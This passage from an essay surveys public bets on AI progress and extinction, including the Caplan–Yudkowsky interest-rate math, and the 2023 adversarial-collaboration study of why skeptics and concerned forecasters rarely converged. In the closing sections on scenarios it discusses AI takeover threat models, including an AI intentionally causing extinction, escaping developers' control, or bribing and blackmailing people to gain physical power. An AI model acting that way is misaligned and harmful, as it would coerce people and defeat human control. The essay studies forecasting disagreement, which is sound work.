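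After losing, Barnett said his basic model was the same, though he had moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still thought AI could do well on tests long before it changed the economy, because of regulation, war and other delays. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one could both accept them, but that also made the result weak evidence for either view.

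Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the offer, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the terms were bad for him. One reader wondered whether people believed in short timelines less than they claimed. Barnett also hadn't looked at the benchmarks closely, and perhaps hardly anyone else had either.

### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has offered to bet on AGI several times. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk over his forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, with an investor raising the stake to $10 million.

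Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published their terms on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
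- write short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours

Two more tasks require professional skill: writing legal briefs with no invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI does the first six, Brundage still needs two of these four.

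A panel of judges will decide the bet. A task can count even if nobody has built a product for it, but it has to be feasible at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They also made the task about proofs easier after a mathematician objected. The AI now has to translate 20 papers out of 20, but only papers that rely on results already in the formal libraries.

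If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident of winning. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation. The odds are therefore closer to a public statement of confidence than to a financial stake. In early 2025, when the bet was new, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

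The bet has just over a year to run. In a 2026 remark quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree. Translating 20 ordinary papers seems unlikely to be far off, now that several independent checkers have accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude. The books and screenplays are much harder to judge because their quality is a matter of taste.

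### Why extinction is hard to bet on

Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. If Maya bets Tom $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she pays him if she is wrong and gets nothing if she is right, so she should refuse at any odds, however worried she is.

In bets on the end of the world, the skeptic usually pays first, so that the other side can use the money before the world would end. In early 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms Caplan sets out in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

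Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so he would win even if an AI took over but left people alive. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. Caplan says he would happily have bet at the same odds against the world ending for any reason, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

To find the break-even probability, let *p* be the chance that the world ends before repayment, *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation, and *T* the number of years. A dollar paid in *T* years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. The pessimist receives one dollar and repays two if the world survives, so the bet is even when

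1 = (1 − p) × 2 / (1 + r)^T

which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

A pessimist whose own probability is higher than this should accept the bet, and so should a skeptic whose probability is lower. The 2017 bet lasts 13 years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That bet lasts a little under four years, which is rounded up to four in the table.

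| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Below zero | 27% |

At a real interest rate of about 5.5%, the break-even probability for the 2017 bet falls to zero, because $100 would grow to $200 in 13 years anyway. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. He is right, and this makes it hard to use the bet to measure beliefs about AI. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 3% after inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. He wouldn't have to repay either debt if the world ended, so the bank loan is the better deal however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan's choice between betting and investing doesn't depend on the probability of doom either, since neither would be of any use to him if the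 world ended.

### Credit risk and the value of money

The comparison with a bank works only if the pessimist can get the loan, and lenders want to be repaid. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. One reason may be that lenders require collateral. In the comments on an earlier bet of his, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn says he can only get loans backed by cryptocurrency, at around 10% interest. Someone who has to put up collateral worth more than the loan can't use the loan to spend more than they own. Most worried people also don't expect the world to end in the next few years. A person who puts the risk at 20% by 2100, for example, will probably have to pay the money back.

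Caplan runs the same risk as a bank. If *q* is the chance that the pessimist pays up in a world that survives, the skeptic's break-even probability becomes

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / (2q)

With 2% interest over 13 years, Caplan breaks even at a 35% chance of the world ending if repayment is certain, but at 19% if the chance of repayment is 80%. If the chance of repayment is below 65%, he loses on average even if he is certain that the world will survive. He has reason to wonder whether he will be repaid, since people who expect the world to end have little reason to save. Under the bet's terms, Yudkowsky's debt passes to his heirs, but only if they inherit more than $200 from him.

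The pessimist could reassure the skeptic by setting the repayment aside, but would then gain nothing, as a commenter on Colbourn's earlier bet pointed out. The skeptic had paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and Colbourn would owe money if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The commenter thought Colbourn would do better to give his own money to PauseAI straight away than to set aside twice as much as security.

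Money can also be worth different amounts at different times. Colbourn wanted PauseAI to have the money while it could still affect what happened. Yudkowsky may find it easy to repay Caplan $200 if AI has made everyone rich by 2030. Suppose he expects a dollar in 2030 to matter half as much to him as a dollar did in 2017, beyond the effect of interest. Repaying two dollars in 2030 would then matter no more to him than receiving one dollar in 2017, so he should take Caplan's offer even if he thinks AI is perfectly safe.

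All of this makes moderate fears nearly impossible to detect. Suppose one person gives a 2% chance that the world will end within four years and another gives zero. With interest at 2%, the first would consider $1.10 a fair repayment for each dollar lent for four years, and the second would consider $1.08 fair. The difference is half a percentage point of interest a year, much less than lenders charge for ordinary doubts about a borrower.

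People enter these bets for other reasons anyway. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to help it do so. The skeptic in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* wanted more money to give to animal welfare. He put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, while Colbourn expected AGI within five years and gave a roughly 90% chance of doom if it arrived. Colbourn would have preferred a later deadline, but accepted the end of 2027 to make the bet happen. In the comments on the post, he says that he wanted to show how serious he was, thought a smaller sum wouldn't have the same effect, and had offered to go up to $250,000. Another commenter, who also worries about AI, offered to bet against him on the same terms.

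### What people bet on

Most of the bets are about what AI will be able to do, but a few are about money. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt staked $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if at least two of these happen: OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. The odds imply a 16.7% chance of a crash. With less than a month left and the industry still growing fast, Abramovitch will almost certainly win.

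Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, which he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it has. Karnofsky suspected the change would be dramatic but didn't know if it would be good or bad, so he wins whether the change is good or bad. A bet like this can show whether AI is powerful, but the 2023 study found that people could agree about that and still disagree widely about the danger.

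Apart from the bets on extinction, hardly anyone has bet on the dangers of AI. Bets on an accident that kills thousands of people, or on an AI that escapes its developers' control for a month, would be easier to collect on because the winner would still be alive. In the comments on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, one skeptic offers to bet up to $10,000 on large-scale effects of AI, including global catastrophes and unemployment. Someone would have to accept the offer, and the two sides would have to agree on how much AI contributed to a catastrophe.

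The sums are also small compared with what some people have risked in other ways. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a researcher offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and apologizes for not offering more. He had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and he calls the lost income "a bet against the universe".

None of these bets is about what governments will do, which is strange, because anyone can look up a law's date and text. The 2023 study's question about mandatory testing would have suited a bet well, because the two sides disagreed about the answer. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 80%, and the median skeptic put it at 10%. If the skeptic had sold the other a contract for 45 cents that paid $1 on a yes, each would have expected to make 35 cents. But a good crux must also affect what people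 think about the danger, and neither participant would have changed their forecast of catastrophe after losing the bet.

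## Why participants seldom changed their minds

After Matthew Barnett lost his bet on AI benchmarks, his AI timelines were more than 20 years shorter. Arguments alone have rarely had such a large effect. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic's estimate of AI risk was almost the same after eight weeks of reading and discussion, while the concerned group lowered its estimate by a few percentage points, largely because of the news.

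### Misunderstanding

The simplest explanation is that the two sides never understood each other. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed participants at the end of the project, asking for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view.

Participants' summaries of the other side's case often matched what that side argued. Flint, a skeptic, wrote that extinction would take "a series of outcomes" and that a failure at any step would make it highly improbable. Yael, who was concerned, summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to happen. Teshi, who was also concerned, argued that the leading AI labs were reckless and skipped even simple safety measures. Kim, a skeptic, summarized the concerned side's argument as "Even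 if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)".

In the one clear mismatch, skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to cite precaution as a good argument for worry, meaning that an outcome this bad deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That argument appeals most to someone who already thinks the risk is small. Some skeptics may therefore have named the argument they found most persuasive rather than the one their opponents relied on.

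The test was also fairly lenient. The researchers judged the similarity themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to achieve. Their report calls the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

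A call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, who was concerned about AI risk, suggests what the deeper kind might involve. Blake doubted that present safeguards would be enough for powerful AI, and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed, but couldn't see how anyone who believed this could put the risk at about one in a thousand, as Blake did. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possible futures that nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and said that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, humans wouldn't be alive in most of the results. Wesley could repeat Blake's claims but still couldn't see how they led to Blake's estimate.

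Misunderstanding may matter more among AI experts in general, few of whom have spent 80 hours on the subject. In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

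However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but a good summary should have had some visible effect if skeptics had simply never heard the arguments.

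### What arithmetic allows

It would be inconsistent for someone with a very low forecast to expect to raise it much. A present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts the person might later hold, weighted by their probability. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to ending up at 20%, the concerned group's final median.

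This limits how much people can expect to change their minds, but a surprising finding can still shift their views a lot. Kim put the risk at 0.02%, but would raise it to 5% if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. These estimates are consistent because Kim gave that finding only a 0.1% chance.

A skeptic would need a lot of evidence to move from a 0.1% forecast of catastrophe to 20%. Those forecasts are odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, so the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To move from 25% to 0.1%, a concerned participant would need evidence about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe isn't coming as if it is.

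Conversation seldom supplies anything like this. It can help when someone mentions a fact the listener didn't know, or points out something that follows from the listener's own beliefs. But someone with coherent beliefs has already taken into account the arguments they know, including those they expect to hear again. For example, if Maya is sure that tomorrow's conversation will make her more worried, she should already be more worried.

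One skeptic noticed that they had broken this rule. On a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized their forecast must be too low and raised it from one in 100 million to one in ten million. They eventually settled on one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

The arithmetic explains why a coherent skeptic would expect their forecast to stay about the same, but not why the two groups started 250-fold apart or why they hardly treated each other's forecasts as evidence. If Tom thinks Maya is as careful and well informed as he is, he should move his forecast toward hers when he hears it, even before she gives a reason. One skeptic did double their forecast, to 0.02%, because most of the other participants' forecasts were higher, citing the "Wisdom of the crowds".

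### Different standards of evidence

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics applied the term to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would keep living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

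The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Blake pointed to earlier scares about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug, which many people at the time had thought were well reasoned. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Wesley thought comparisons with past scares were less useful for AI than for ordinary forecasts, and preferred to argue about AI directly.

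Each side also thought that its opponents' outcome required many things to happen at once. Teshi described the difference well. Skeptics list the events that would have to occur for humanity to go extinct and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Suppose that extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance:

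0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, although none of the individual probabilities looks extreme. The first result is too low if there are other routes to extinction or if one step makes the next more likely, and the second is too high if people can recover from a failure.

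The same person can reach very different estimates by different methods. A skeptic who had put the risk at 0.2% worked through a series of questions from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and got an estimate about a hundred times lower. They then lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, explaining that they had been "hedging up", partly because nobody can know what will happen so far ahead.

These habits make it hard for either side to say anything the other will count as evidence. A skeptic hears another theoretical reason to expect AI to seek power as one more step in a long theoretical argument, while a concerned participant may think a comparison to another scare that came to nothing is irrelevant. Blake told Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", with an exception for theories well grounded in something like mathematics.

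Participants did respond to evidence of a kind they already accepted. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that other human species had fared less badly after ours appeared than the participant had thought. Gus, a skeptic, would move from 0.5% to 5% if evaluators found the three dangerous abilities, because that would be a demonstration rather than a thought experiment.

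Field found a similar division among AI experts. Some tended to regard AI as a tool people can control, while others expected it to become an agent they can't control. He connects this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers the limits of very advanced systems. One respondent complained that a reading naively extrapolated from a graph, which "anyone with a scientific brain" would know not to do.

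I think different standards of evidence best explain the 2023 result, but the support for this is informal. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred worldviews from what participants wrote and said, and didn't measure them separately. Three skeptics did name the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the other group. But to show that a general distrust of theory causes low forecasts of AI risk, researchers would need to check whether the same people also distrust long arguments about other subjects, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest as future work.

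### Whose opinion counts

People who disagree about evidence will probably also disagree about who is good at judging it. The study's scores showed that each group expected to learn much more if experts on its own side changed their minds than if experts on the other side did.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers reason badly now can easily imagine them becoming less worried in 2030 for equally bad reasons. A concerned participant can think the same about superforecasters who become more worried. Blake thought the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Anyone who agrees with Wesley that past cases are a poor guide to AI has less reason to be impressed by superforecasters' record of forecasting elections and wars.

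One skeptic's forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried, reasoning that worried people are more likely to prevent a disaster. The skeptic called this a "warning paradox" and gave it as a reason for not following the experts.

Neither group was obviously wrong to discount the other's judgment, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about 2100. But without that trust they had to settle every point by argument, and they disagreed about which arguments were good.

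### Careers, reputations and commitment

Participants may also have had personal reasons to keep their views. An AI safety researcher who decided that the risk was 0.1% might have to find a new career, and perhaps new friends. A superforecaster who put it at 20% might lose a reputation for good sense. Even without such pressures, people are good at protecting their views. Kahneman and Treisman, for example, each explained away results that they had agreed would count against them.

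Rosenberg and colleagues mention social incentives, personality and motivated reasoning as possible causes, but didn't test them. The study's setup gives some reason to doubt that public reputation was the main one. FRI paid participants by the hour whatever they concluded, and the report gave them false names, so a safety researcher could have lowered their estimate of the risk from 25% to 5% without colleagues finding out from the report. But participants may still have wanted to be consistent, or to avoid concluding that they had chosen the wrong career.

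How participants were chosen probably mattered more. People who can defend a position for eight weeks, as FRI's recruits had to, have usually heard the main objections and found answers that satisfy them. People with less settled views might change their minds more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence on this. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

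| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers moved most, and this wasn't because they had started lower, since people's estimates before the event had little to do with how much they knew. After a single hour, the average newcomer had moved by 12 percentage points, while the median skeptic in the 2023 study moved by 0.02 in two months. (The comparison flatters the event, because 12 points is a much bigger step for someone at 0.1% than for someone at 50%.)

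However, the survey measured familiarity with the arguments, not commitment to a view, and a person can know the arguments well without having a firm view or a job that depends on one. The arithmetic explanation fits the result just as well, because the event gave newcomers more new information than it gave people who had read the book. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, so those who were surprised by the arguments may have given lower answers.

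Other reasons for caution are that one of the study's two authors was the speaker, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The experts' decline also comes from just two people. Even so, the pattern suggests that FRI would have seen more change in opinion if it had recruited people who were still undecided.

Strong opinions don't always prevent people from changing their minds. In the adversarial collaboration on political ideology, Bowes and colleagues asked Americans to rate the accuracy of claims such as "The U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents than under Republican presidents". They then showed participants evidence for the claim and asked again. In the second of their two studies, between 54% and 67% of participants moved toward the evidence, depending on the topic, and the average change was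 about 14 points on a 100-point scale. People with more extreme politics moved only slightly less. In both studies combined, each standard deviation of extremity reduced the change by 1 to 1.5 points. However, participants had little at stake when reconsidering a claim about past presidents in an anonymous survey, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### What new evidence can do

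The psychologists in these projects could produce evidence that neither side had seen. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a dispute over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. The researchers used language models to list the competing claims and propose experiments, which they then refined into two studies. People did overestimate the share more when the group was also a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

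This dispute was much narrower than the one about AI risk, and two experiments could address it directly. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we can't tell whether the language models caused the convergence. But we would expect such convergence if new results change minds more easily than discussion does.

Results don't always settle a disagreement, even when both sides helped design the experiment. The adversaries in the political study agreed on the size and direction of the effects, but they had deliberately not set a minimum size that would count as meaningful. Afterward, they acknowledged that the results could be seen as supporting either the view that conservatives are more rigid or the view that the left and right are equally rigid.

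News about AI policy was the closest thing to a new result in the 2023 study. It led three concerned participants to lower their forecasts, even though their group had expected policy to make little difference. All eleven members of the group said they would be less worried if a package of AI regulations passed, but this question ranked only sixteenth of 37 by how much they expected to learn from the answer.

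Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers are inconsistent with what happened. They may be right, but they are comparing a group's forecasts with the behavior of three individuals, who may have expected policy to matter more than the others did. The three may also have learned something that the policy questions didn't cover. One of them said the response had exceeded their already fairly high expectations. If people do misjudge what will change their minds, a search for cruxes that relies on their predictions will miss some of the most important ones.

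### Whether they should have moved more

Two people who have already considered each other's arguments may both be right to keep their forecasts if neither offers new evidence, so an unchanged forecast isn't always a failure. Pressure to agree could even do harm. If two participants each moved halfway toward the other to be polite, their forecasts would look like a consensus, but anyone who relied on them would know less about what either really thinks.

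A conversation can also succeed by showing people what they disagree about. Blake and Wesley began their call with a long list of possible disagreements and ended it without a crux that they could turn into a forecast. But they traced much of their disagreement to a single question, whether the world's complexity makes human survival more or less likely. Wesley thought this accounted for most of the difference between their forecasts. The adversaries in the political study also arrived at a better question, and advised other psychologists to stop looking for a general link between ideology and rigidity and to study the situations in which the link is strong.

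This defense has limits. Coherent beliefs can still be wrong, and forecasts of 0.12% and 20% can't both be good estimates of the same risk. Clarifying a disagreement is also most useful when people learn from it what to investigate next. But Wesley told the moderator that most of the disagreements with Blake were "not resolvable by forecasts", and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether complexity protects us.

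## Were the cruxes about scenarios?

Whether complexity protects us is a question about how to reason, and Blake and Wesley could have had much the same argument about nuclear war. Other disagreements were about AI itself: what goals it would have, how quickly it would improve, and whether anyone would stop it. Describing the possible catastrophes in more detail might settle part of the dispute if those disagreements matter most. It won't help much if the sides differ mainly over how to reason, because skeptics will regard the added detail as more speculation.

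### Five kinds of disagreement

The disagreements that came up in these efforts fall roughly into five kinds.

Some cruxes were about how a catastrophe would happen. Gus, one of the skeptics in the 2023 study, gave a sentient AI about a 15% chance of seeking human extinction, and thought a few other skeptics would call that high. Riley, on the concerned side, thought an AI could cause a catastrophe without wanting people dead, because a badly misaligned system might take the energy and materials that people need to live.

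Others are about when it would happen. James, another skeptic, would have given a substantially different answer for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because he thought it would take a long time to build such an AI, a long time for it to become misaligned and a long time for it to kill everyone.

People also disagree about how society would respond. James compared humanity to an immune system that would react to the first signs of harm, while Riley expected regulation to come years after the first problems.

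Some disagreements are about what counts as evidence, as when Marc Andreessen complained that warnings about AI make no testable predictions. Others are about what to do. Researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment both want regulation, but they differ over whether to prioritize the people who are already worst off.

Disagreements about how a catastrophe would happen, how society would respond, and how fast takeoff would be are about scenarios. Takeoff speed was the main subject of Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations in 2021. A disagreement about the date alone is not about scenarios, since two people could imagine the same takeover, one in 2040 and the other in 2400.

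Scenarios can differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions reinforce each other until society can't recover. Someone watching for a decisive catastrophe could miss an accumulative one.

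The table sorts the main disagreements from the efforts that left a public record.

| Effort | What the sides disagreed about | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Whether one project could suddenly get ahead of the world | How |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Whether AI could do great science without becoming a dangerous planner | How |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Whether weaker AI would transform the world first | How |
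| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Whether advanced AI would arrive in time and have a way to kill everyone | When, how |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI's arrival and goals, the difficulty of killing everyone, the human response, trust in theory | When, how, response, evidence |
| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, 2023 | How much current systems still lacked | When |
| AI ethics and AI alignment, 2024 | Whether uncontrollable agents are likely, and whose interests come first | How, what to do |
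| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Whether strong AGI is close, and whether automated research would cause an explosion | When, how |
| LeCun and Yampolskiy, from podcasts | Whether AI will improve gradually, whether good AI can stop bad AI, whether past technologies are a guide | How, response, evidence |

Disagreements about how a catastrophe would happen appear in eight of the nine rows, and disagreements about timing appear in four, though the sorting is partly a matter of judgment. Including the public bets would add several more disagreements about timing, since most were about what AI would be able to do by a certain date. Only one row includes a disagreement about what to do, but most of these efforts were meant to discuss forecasts, so this doesn't show that people agree about policy.

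*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short 80,000 Hours article based on an interview with Ezra Karger, describes the disagreement similarly. According to Karger's research, skeptics expect change to be gradual, the two sides disagree about whether people can coordinate to regulate AI, and skeptics think the world is more resilient than the other side does. These are all features of a scenario, but someone could also have views on all three about the world in general without having thought much about AI.

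### What the two groups expected by 2100

The best evidence that the groups in the 2023 study had different scenarios in mind comes from a survey that one of the participants suggested. Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone a list of outcomes that didn't overlap, and told them to assume that nothing other than AI would cause extinction. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. Well-being meant how people in the median country rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

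| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
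| Well-being below 4, mainly through misalignment, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI doesn't exist | 12% | 10% |

The groups disagreed most about AI intentionally causing extinction. The concerned group's unrounded median for this was 800 times the skeptics'. The ratio was 300 for extinction by accident or as a side effect, and about 18 for extinction through human misuse. For non-extinction outcomes, the medians differed by a factor of about five at most.

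The two groups also ranked the three routes to extinction differently. The concerned group thought deliberate misuse was by far the least likely, while the skeptics thought it was the most likely. The skeptics' ranking depends on differences of about a hundredth of a percentage point, so it could easily be due to chance. The concerned group's ranking is much clearer, since its median for intentional extinction by AI was 24 times its median for misuse.

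The concerned group expected powerful AI to change life enormously, for better or worse. The skeptics gave more weight to futures in which people's lives stay closer to what they are now, or in which powerful AI exists but few people use it. The skeptics also gave a higher probability to AI making life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state, so the concerned group wasn't gloomier about every outcome. It gave almost three times as high a probability as the skeptics did to a world in which the median country rates its life above 8, far above today's level.

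These are differences in what people think powerful AI would do, which makes this a strong case that the groups disagreed about scenarios.

### The next thousand years

The same survey also supports the opposite reading. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the bad outcomes in the first six rows of the table and asked when one of them might happen.

| One of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
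|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group's figures imply a 40% chance of at least one bad outcome, and the skeptics' imply 30%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians don't have to be consistent.) The groups therefore seem to agree roughly on how likely AI is to go badly wrong, though they disagree about when.

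The two groups were even further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider such a displacement bad.

The similar totals show less agreement than they seem to, however, because they combine six very different outcomes. By 2100, low well-being accounts for about 6.5 of the skeptics' 7.6 percentage points, and extinction for less than 0.1. In the concerned group, the medians for the three routes to extinction make up about two thirds of the total for the six outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about the outcomes separately for later centuries. So the skeptics' 20% for the years after 2200 might mostly reflect extinction, or mostly a future in which people are unhappy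 and live under surveillance. In the second case, the two groups would agree on the total but not on which outcomes account for most of it.

The dispute over dates also turns out to depend on how AI would gain power. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so the skeptics weren't expecting a long wait for clever machines. They were expecting about 350 years to pass between clever machines and machines that run the world. The researchers looked through the skeptics' written explanations and called three of them to find out why, and got several reasons:

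- Some important jobs would still need people even if AI could do 95% of mental work, much as self-driving cars have been held up by rare situations.
- Machines would take longer to master physical tasks than mental ones, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources.
- AI might run out of useful training data before it could compete with people at everything.
- People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

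Quentin, from the concerned group, answered the point about physical abilities by saying that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of what it needed through computer systems. This is a disagreement about how a takeover would work, and if Quentin is right, there is one less reason for the later date. The difference between 2045 and 2450 therefore comes partly from different scenarios.

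### Doubts about scenarios of any kind

A stronger argument against the scenario reading is that many skeptics doubted that anyone should base forecasts on accounts of the future, rather than offering a rival account. Pascal, a concerned participant, included among the skeptics' best arguments that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Gus remarked in a discussion of what an AI might want, "Once the thought experiments start, they can go on a long time."

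Wesley ran into this problem on the call with Blake when describing a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose driver can steer but can't brake. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but was fairly sure it would happen unless someone fixed the engine. Blake thought the comparison was partly valid and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash. But Blake said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1.

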